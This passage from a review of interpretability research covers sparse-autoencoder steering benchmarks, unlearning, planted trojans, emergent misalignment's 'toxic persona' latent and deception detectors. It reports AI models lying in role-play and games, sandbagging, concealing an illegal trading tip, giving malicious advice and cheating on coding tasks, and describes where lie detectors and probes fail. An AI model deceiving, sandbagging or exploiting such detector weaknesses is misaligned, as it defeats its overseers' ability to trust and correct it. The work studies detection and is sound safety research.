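Here $T^+$ is the set of tokens in texts with the concept, $T^-$ the set in texts without it, and $a_t$ the activation at token $t$. Steering then adds the direction at a chosen strength:

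$$a' = a + \alpha\, m\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The factor $m$ is the concept's highest activation in the data, which puts different concepts on a similar scale, and $\alpha$ is the strength to tune.

The model answers ten instructions per concept at several strengths. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

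$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. Five of the instructions are used to choose the strength, and the other five are used to test it.

In the comparison, prompting means putting an instruction before the user's request. GPT-4o-mini writes this instruction from a template that *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reproduces. The template requires responses to include the concept even when it "doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context". ReFT-r1 trains one direction per concept jointly for detection and steering. The plain SAE method uses the latent whose description supplied the concept, while SAE-A uses the latent that best separates the labelled texts.

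### AxBench's results

These are averages over the four layers for the nine methods that took both tests:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Rank | Steering (0 to 2) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 4 | 0.894 | 1 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 3 | 0.543 | 2 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 1 | 0.239 | 3 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 8 | 0.165 | 4 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 5 | 0.157 | 5 |
| LAT (main direction of differences between activations) | 0.712 | 7 | 0.127 | 6 |
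| PCA (main direction of the activations) | 0.652 | 9 | 0.105 | 7 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 2 | 0.098 | 8 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 6 | 0.026 | 9 |

Finetuning was tested only on steering. LoReFT, which trains small edits to the activations, scored 0.741. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the weights, scored 0.615. Full finetuning, which Wu and colleagues ran only on the 2B model, scored 0.676. Prompting and LoReFT were about equal on the 2B model, so prompting's lead comes from the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 for prompting on the 9B model, so the prompting score seems reliable.

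The detection half is fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, about the same as SAE-A. Every concept on the list started as the description of a latent, which should, if anything, favour SAEs. But the plain SAE scored 0.695, which suggests that many of the descriptions fit their latents badly. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticises the list, because such concepts are often very fine-grained and not organised by domain.

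The squared differences between the two columns of ranks add up to 80, so the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 80}{9 \times 80} \approx 0.33$$

With nine methods, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance nearly 40% of the time. The result also depends heavily on the linear probe, and without it the correlation among the other eight methods is 0.67. Prompting is also a different procedure in the detection test, where a language model reads the text and judges whether the concept is present.

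Two comparisons in the table are more informative than the correlation. DiffMean and the linear probe learn from the same labels and detect equally well, but DiffMean steers more than twice as well, as the geometry of overlapping features would predict. SAE and SAE-A differ only in which latent they use. Choosing latents by their agreement with known labels raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

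### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, testing a proxy metric instead of detection. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six sparsity levels on each of three models. They compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with its steering score, using AxBench's scoring on 100 latents per SAE. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of SAE pairs ranked in the same order by both scores minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It was 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the SAE with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score in about 65% of pairs.

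This link is weak but probably real, although the 90 SAEs, like Chanin's 35, are not independent cases. It was strongest for the sparsest SAEs ($\tau = 0.54$ at about 50 active latents) and disappeared above roughly 500. A strong link would have been surprising, because steering uses the decoder directions, and Chanin's shuffling test showed that these hardly affect the interpretability score.

Wang and colleagues also report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears once they select the latents that steer best. But they base this on a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room to improve, so this correlation doesn't show that interpretability is unrelated to steering among the selected latents.

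### Choosing latents for their effect

Defenders of SAEs reply that AxBench tested badly chosen latents. Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only latents with a high output score. This raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. AxBench reports 0.630 and 0.401 in those layers for ReFT-r1, a supervised method, so the filtered SAEs look competitive with it.

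This comparison favours the filtered latents, however, because their average covers only concepts whose latent passed the filter, while ReFT-r1's covers all 500. The filter doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards a concept whose latent fails it. Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores were also well above AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140 for the same method. They suggest different instructions or an unstable judge as the cause, but the averaging differs too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer, while Arad and colleagues first average each rating over five answers and then take the harmonic mean. For example, one answer might contain the concept but ignore the instruction, with ratings of (2, 0, 2), and another might do the opposite, with ratings of (0, 2, 2). Both score 0 on AxBench, but averaging the ratings first gives (1, 1, 2) and a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never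 lower a score, so the fairest baseline for measuring the improvement is their own unfiltered results.

Wang and colleagues tried another filter, which keeps latents that strongly change how concentrated the model's next-word probabilities are. It raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B, while filtering by output score gave 0.233 and 0.255. For each SAE, they tried several groups of latents and kept the one that steered best, which may account for part of the gain.

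*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled SAE latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They matched latents to tags by a version of the F1 score, kept the 50 best pairs per forum, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several forums the SAE came close to AxBench's LoRA score. It still scored below prompting. Prompting also did better on simple tags such as "baseball" than on AxBench's descriptions, so part of the SAE's gain probably comes from easier concepts.

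Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing the output-score filter made little difference, so latents chosen mainly for agreeing with known labels steered well, unlike SAE-A's. This may be because they could search all pairs of latents and tags for the best matches, whereas SAE-A needed a latent for every concept on a fixed list. Close agreement with labels may predict good steering for the few best latents and still be a poor way to find a latent for a particular concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, across several methods and tasks, that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer.

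Researchers may be able to screen latents without running the model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that how closely other decoder directions surround a latent's own partly predicts how much steering it needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, though, this closeness predicted only whether a latent could steer at all.

### Learning from prompts

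Supervised methods have come closer to prompting than SAEs have. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, include several of AxBench's creators. They train a vector $v$ on pairs of answers with and without the concept. When they add $v$, the model should prefer the answer with the concept. When they remove it from the activations by

$$a' = a - \frac{\max(0,\ a \cdot v)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

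the model should prefer the other answer. This substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion parameters. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to produce the steering vector from a description, and on new descriptions it finished only slightly behind prompting.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a prompt does to the activations. They ran the same answer through the model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted. The prompt changed the activations at some tokens strongly and barely touched others, whereas most steering methods push equally hard everywhere. So they let the activation itself set the strength:

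$$a' = a + \alpha \,\max(0,\ w \cdot a + b)\, v$$

$w$, $b$ and $v$ were trained to imitate the prompt's effect on answers where the prompt had worked. The best versions compare favourably with prompting on AxBench.

All three methods need labelled answers or working prompts for training, so their success is better evidence for steering in general than for finding concepts without labels. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports a result more favourable to sparse features. It steers answers towards six levels of thinking from an educational taxonomy. Optimising sparse features beat the same kind of optimisation on dense activations at five of the six levels, though at one of those five only by 1.399 to 1.389.

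Prompting is also an unusually strong baseline, because chat models are extensively trained to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products. For safety, the more important cases are those where an instruction can't be trusted to work. For example, a deceptive model may not become honest when asked, so some auditors have tried steering models towards honesty. Users can also persuade a model to ignore its instructions. When Wu, Yu and colleagues used their vectors to suppress a concept, the suppression withstood jailbreaks that defeated the equivalent prompt.

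### Removing dangerous knowledge

Steering away from a concept could also stop a model from giving out dangerous knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this on two small Gemma models with multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model.

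In one study, researchers looked for latents that fired often on weapons-related biology text but on no more than about 1% of tokens from Wikipedia. Whenever a chosen latent fired, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number, because setting it to zero had no effect. In one case study, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99 when a latent for natural selection was set to zero. When the latent was set to about −20, the model gave one particular wrong answer with the same confidence. This looks more like redirecting the model than making it forget, since a model that had forgotten the fact should have been guessing.

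The baseline was RMU, which finetunes the model to scramble its activations on dangerous text and preserve them on ordinary text. On Gemma-2-2B, both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE edits reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, more than RMU did, but did less harm to the prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues conclude that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to change a great deal for the approach to succeed. The SAE edits also leave the weights unchanged, so they could only protect a model that users can't download.

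To test whether the latents' directions mattered, Farrell and colleagues used the chosen latents to determine when to intervene but pushed the activations along the directions of random other latents. This worked much worse on Gemma-2-2B but just as well on the older model, where recognising the biology text and disrupting the computation may have been enough. In causal editing, SAEs with partly random directions also came close to trained ones, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the SAE found the right direction.

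Google DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research a lower priority partly because of Smith and colleagues' disappointing test on harmful requests. Smith and colleagues write that this test would not have changed the team's plans by itself, but AxBench's steering results, Farrell and colleagues' unlearning results and Kantamneni and colleagues' probing experiments also influenced the decision.

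## Debugging models and datasets

Google DeepMind's team still found SAEs useful for one task, finding faults in its own data. Tests that plant a known answer have a longer history in debugging than in work on SAEs. By 2020, researchers were planting faults in image classifiers to see whether explanation tools would reveal them. These tests closely resemble practical debugging, because both involve looking for a bug.

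### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs, using images with every bird placed against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They tested 15 feature attribution methods, which produce saliency maps (heat maps of the important pixels). The simplest is the gradient,

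$$M(x) = \lvert \nabla_x F(x) \rvert$$

where $F(x)$ is the classifier's score for its answer on image $x$. The map is brightest where a small change to a pixel would change the score most.

The maps highlighted the background. Their visual similarity to the expected map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. But Adebayo and colleagues built the expected map partly from each method's own heat map of the empty background. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a plain mask that put all the weight on the background and none on the animal, and two scored below 0.08. One of those two, VarGrad, had the highest score against the expected map.

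Other bugs were harder to see. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, an image's heat map looked much the same whether the classifier had learned from the right label or the wrong one (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). They also reset a network's weights layer by layer, as a coding error might. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods gave almost the same maps after the upper layers had been reset.

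In one study, 54 people played quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and rated each classifier's readiness for customers from 1 to 5. The classifier that relied on backgrounds got a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, while a sound one got 3 or 4. Most participants noticed that the heat map highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Participants rejected the classifier with flipped labels more firmly (medians of 1 and 2), mainly because they could see its wrong answers. For most of the bugs, they relied on the simple baseline of looking at predictions instead of the heat maps.

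### When nobody mentions the cue

An engineer checking a medical classifier may not know that a hospital's tag on the X-rays predicts the label. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs. They planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag.

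To check that a classifier had learned the cue, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes, and measured

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{the classifier now answers } j)$$

where $j$ is the class that the cue accompanied in training. They counted a classifier as defective if this score was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

On hand X-rays with the tag, the defective classifier's heat maps resembled the correct explanation, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81. But the sound classifier's maps also resembled it (0.46 to 0.61), so a map that highlights the tag is weak evidence that the classifier relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues then compared the two classifiers' maps on X-rays without the tag, which might be the only images an engineer has. If the maps are similar, an engineer can't use them to detect the defect. Their similarity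 was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Even the three methods with lower similarity are little help to an engineer who has no sound classifier to compare with and only images without the tag.

On all three datasets, Guided Backpropagation did best of the four methods when the cue was known and worst when it was absent. It also gave the strongest false alarms. Anyone who chose a method by how well it confirmed the planted tag would have picked the worst one for discovering an unknown cue.

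The study also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only medical concepts, TCAV gave no clear sign of the tag.

Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

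| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both TCAV and the warning rejected the defective classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools works when the user doesn't know the cue. That may be slightly too harsh. Even without a warning, heat maps and TCAV lowered the defective classifier's rating from 4 to 3, and a doubtful tester might investigate further. Still, confirming a suspected bug was clearly easier than discovering an unknown one.

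### Trojans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) set the task of discovering 12 trojans they had planted in a network that sorts photos into 1,000 classes. A trojan is an association between a trigger and a wrong answer.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the trojans work |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
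| Visual style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes it "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | A fork makes it "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans worked only on images of one class, such as a green star that made the network classify wallets as orangutans. For each patch or style, the researchers altered one in 3,000 training images, and for each natural object they relabelled about one in 1,500. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points. An ordinary test set contains no emoji stickers, so good test results would not have ruled out this kind of bug.

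Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools on images that contained the trigger patch, which gave the tools an unfair advantage. Most still located the patch little or no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

Feature synthesis doesn't need images with the trigger. It searches for an image that produces a chosen answer $t$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x F_t(x)$$

Here $F_t$ is the network's score for class $t$. Methods differ mainly in which images $x$ they allow. Some allow only images that an image generator can produce. The comparison covered seven existing methods and two new ones. For each method, 100 people looked at the ten best images for every trojan and picked the trigger from eight options.

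With any single method, people were right at most 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The best methods included two that generate adversarial patches and one that searches real photos for patches with the same effect. None succeeded with the style trojans. Visualising the internal neurons most associated with the wrong answer worked less well than visualising the output for that answer, perhaps because networks spread a concept over many neurons. People did best when shown the images from all nine methods, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

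Even this test provided part of the answer. The methods were given the affected class out of 1,000, and the participants knew that one of eight triggers was correct. Casper and colleagues also warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be much easier to find than real bugs. But they don't think failing their benchmark is necessarily strong evidence against a tool, because 12 trojans and one survey format cover only a small part of debugging.

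A later competition used the same benchmark. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that the entries set a new record but that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remained difficult. The method in *TextCAVs* (2024) came third and identified all four of the competition's secret trojans, which is a case of discovery. It tests concepts described in words, so a user can try many without collecting images for each.

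An investigator can search for an unknown trigger by testing each concept on a long list, but this also produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level that Adebayo and colleagues used, testing 1,000 irrelevant concepts would flag about 50 by chance. The investigator would then need to add each suspected trigger to ordinary images and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Errors in real datasets

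Researchers have used SAEs to find errors that nobody planted. While building their harmful-request detector, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. They then realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The two sets also had other formatting differences, such as brackets at the end of a prompt.

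Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks using only probes, unless they had also read through the data. They do not report trying a simpler method on the same problem, though counting how often each character occurs in the two classes might have been enough. They also note that the fault was in the data, so an SAE for a small model could help check data meant for a larger one.

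Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a simpler method would reveal the same things as theirs. In a dataset of texts written by people or by ChatGPT, a latent that fired mainly on punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. For comparison, they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. The probe scored punctuation highest, so looking at the text that most activated it led to the same diagnosis.

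This works with any linear probe and needs no SAE. But a probe combines all its cues into one score, so the strongest cue may hide the others, whereas an SAE can represent each cue with a separate latent. SAE latents also come with ready-made descriptions, though these can be misleading. One latent described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" detected Italy with an AUROC of 0.989.

A latent for ungrammatical text also revealed mislabelled sentences in CoLA, an established collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent often fired on sentences labelled grammatical, and many of these turned out to contain mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same problem with an ordinary probe, by reading the sentences where its predictions differed from the labels. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and treated the majority answer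 as correct. By this standard, 25% of the labels were wrong. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels, so some of the supposed errors may be matters of judgement.

On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe, probably because the probe had learned from the faulty labels and the latent hadn't. This is a point in favour of SAEs. But over all the sentences, the latent, the probe and the original labels were about equally accurate, so only about half of the latent's disagreements with the labels were label errors, however much their mistakes overlapped. For example, if 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a classifier also makes 250 mistakes, 100 of them on the same sentences, it disagrees with 150 wrong labels and 150 correct ones. The latent found more label errors than the probe, but someone would still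 have to check the labels it flagged.

Latents found in one kind of text can also fail on another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that latents must be stable across contexts to be useful for debugging, and cites a refusal feature that was found in chat-formatted data but did not generalize to web text.

### The toxic persona

SAEs have also helped explain a fault in a model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions (emergent misalignment). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on bad advice in eight subjects. One model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers planted the bad advice,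 but nothing in it called for general malice, so the case falls between a planted test and a natural fault.

They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents and 44 prompts that bring out the misbehaviour. For each latent $j$, they calculated the change in its average activation:

$$\Delta_j = \bar f_j^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_j^{\,\text{before}}$$

Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 latents that had increased most and steered the original GPT-4o with each. They then tuned the steering strength for the 40 with the strongest effect, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept ten. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others concern sarcasm.

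Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. Adding it also lowered the original model's training loss on every bad-advice dataset and raised the loss on almost every good-advice one. This suggests that training strengthened the latent because playing a toxic character makes bad advice easier to predict. Together, these tests are much better evidence of the latent's role than its description alone.

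Wang and colleagues write that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods, but they give no measured comparison. They cite work by Soligo and colleagues, in which a difference-in-means vector also caused misalignment when added and reduced it when removed. Finding such a direction therefore doesn't require an SAE. Some misaligned reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which anyone could read. Fixing the problem didn't require an SAE either, since fine-tuning on a small amount of secure code for 35 steps restored good behaviour on the main test.

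Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, so they repeated the first step using 100 examples from each training dataset instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent then ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read the descriptions of the top 100 might have become suspicious. But two of the ten important latents were outside the top 1,000, and testing which latents cause misbehaviour still requires knowing what misbehaviour to measure.

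The number of irrelevant features is also a problem. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the comparison on several models and classified by hand the features that changed most. Most were unrelated to alignment, such as features for the structure of a conversation. Yet features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play increased in every model, while those for refusal and empathetic language decreased, so the pattern is not specific to GPT-4o.

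The latent might serve as an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The score became positive only with 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the same test but was more deceptive on others. But the latent stayed fairly inactive in models fine-tuned on human-written answers, even though some of these models gave harmful but rather incoherent advice. Wang and colleagues think this was a different effect, so an inactive latent doesn't mean that a model is behaving well.

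It was unclear whether the latent had caused the change or only reflected it afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this by extracting a persona direction before any misaligned model exists, then intervening on it with matched random controls. This makes the causal explanation more convincing, but outperforming a random direction is much easier than outperforming another debugging method.

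### Faults from ordinary training

NLAs, which belong to the newer generation of tools, helped trace a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or Chinese. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, NLA descriptions suggested that the model was making an assumption about the user's first language. Anthropic then searched the training data and found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had not. The post doesn't say whether anyone tried a simpler search. Running a language detector over prompts and replies could have found such examples directly, although someone would first have had to suspect a mismatch.

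OpenAI traced another training fault by examining outputs and rewards. As OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts, complaints about ChatGPT's overfamiliar tone prompted an investigation into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher had noticed goblins and gremlins in its answers. Mentions of goblins had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of these mentions. Per response, that is

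$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

times the rate elsewhere. Such a large difference made the personality's training an obvious place to look. OpenAI found that one reward signal there scored answers with creature words above otherwise similar answers, as Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports. The company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time it found the cause, and that model had the same habit.

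## Detecting deception

Once somebody had noticed the goblins, anyone could confirm them by reading ChatGPT's answers. But people can't tell whether a model is lying just by reading its answers, because a deceptive answer may be identical to an honest one. Access to a model's activations should therefore help most with detecting deception, but researchers also find it especially hard to check that a deception detector works.

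### What counts as a lie

To test a lie detector, researchers need answers they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They can get these by telling a model to give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. The greater danger is strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to reach a goal. Labelling an answer as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label as strategic deception.

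A false answer may be a reflex, like a stick insect's camouflage, which misleads predators without any plan. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the insect than like a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. To show that a behaviour is strategic, researchers have to vary the situation and check whether the behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about its audience.

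Role-play is another problem. In one item from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and facial expression. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked it who would write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. An actor speaking false lines doesn't deceive the audience, so a detector may be right not to flag this answer.

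A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often treat a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, and count a different answer under pressure as a lie. But with a system prompt that identified it as Qwen, another company's model, Gemini maintained this identity so firmly that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think its belief had changed. If they are right, this method would count an honest mistake as a lie.

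A valid test therefore needs a model that says something false while believing otherwise, takes the situation as real, and says it because of the effect on its listener. Some of the lies must also not show in the model's written reasoning, since otherwise a detector that only recognizes openly stated plans would pass. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several workarounds, such as detecting any statement the model believes to be false, taking labels from its written reasoning, or training a known belief into it. They find these useful but not sufficient, and most later experiments depend on at least one of these workarounds.

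### Probes trained on instructed lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a linear probe on pairs of factual statements, one with a system prompt asking for honesty and the other with a system prompt asking for deception. The probe scores every token of an answer, and the answer counts as deceptive if the average score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of ordinary chat answers should reach. Apollo tested the probe on role-play, on a simulated trading agent that conceals an illegal tip from its boss, and on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo reported that the probe caught 96% of deceptive answers in the role-play test.

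*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in Apollo's code. The code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges each answer by its average token score. Correcting the threshold lowered detection to 73.2%, so the old threshold must have been too low, and the probe must have flagged more than 1% of honest answers. Still, 73% is far better than chance, so what the probe learned from instructed lies did carry over to role-play.

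Transfer from role-play to the other tests was weaker. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Apollo's role-play data using Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.87 when the trading agent had to confirm its story, 0.71 when the agent reported to its boss, and 0.61 for sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each test reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only the 100 main directions of variation in the role-play data, so the activations contained enough information to do better, but the role-play probe had picked a direction that worked mainly for role-play.

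Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each of the 100 directions from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and rate how generally each direction would apply. Restricting a probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its score from 0.71 to 0.88 on the report to the boss, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. Interpreting the directions therefore helped on a safety task, though the result comes from a single model and a single training set.

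### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench to cover lies that differ in subject and in the model's reason for lying. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of its datasets to compare probes on raw activations with probes on SAE latents. They trained both on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration from another dataset. The table shows the AUROC of logistic probes on Gemma-2-27B. The last column gives a rough ceiling from a probe trained on half of each dataset, using the activations after a follow-up question.

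| What the model lies about | Raw activations | SAE latents | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is, for example whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| The answer to a question about weapons or hacking | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

As with harmful requests, the SAE didn't improve detection. Neither probe transferred well to most of the lies. On another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, most probes had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.16 on the last dataset, so they usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing such a probe's scores would make it fairly accurate, but an investigator without labels wouldn't know to do that.

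Wrong labels may explain part of the failure. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check one version of the weapons dataset, and its judgments differed from 34% of the labels on supposed lies. The check also suggested that nearly a third of the underlying exam questions have a wrong or ambiguous answer key, so some answers labeled as lies may be correct.

Detectors that don't use probes also generalize poorly to new types of lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from the Gemma-3 family to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others, barely better than asking without fine-tuning. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters also worked on models playing chess badly on purpose, but training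 on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned surface features of each setting. The baseline of simply asking a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

### Latents labelled "deception"

An auditor with an SAE might skip training a detector and watch the latents whose automatic descriptions mention lying. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. They made each model the secret leader, gave it an invented record of the first rounds, then had the other players ask about its loyalty. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only a few times.

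On Gemma, latents described as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected latents, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. On Llama 3.3 70B, DeLeeuw and colleagues turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down, and the model kept lying, although the same procedure did stop it from mentioning bananas. These latents probably represent deception as a topic. They would then fire on a text about betrayal but miss a player's lie such as "I am a Liberal", which contains no words about deception.

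DeLeeuw and colleagues got clearer results when they compared all latents, whatever their labels, on 149 prompts about insider trading. The latents separated cases where the model made the trade from cases where it refused. But the most distinctive latents concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may have detected trading rather than dishonesty. The study is small and preliminary, but it gives auditors good reason to test a latent on real lies before trusting its label.

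### Lies instilled by training

A model told to lie has the instruction in its context, but a dangerous model would have acquired its reasons for lying during training. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied seven families of openly available models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The team that built an auditing game for sandbagging likewise wrote that its own models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

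So Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms of their own from two Qwen models. Some assume that the user is a woman, mention this in their written reasoning, and deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately fail maths questions in English. The researchers kept only lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the beliefs affected behaviour in new situations. For instance, a model that assumes the user is a woman should use feminine endings when asked to translate a message into French. The models with this belief acted on it in 60% of such cases on one base model and 78% on the other.

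The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
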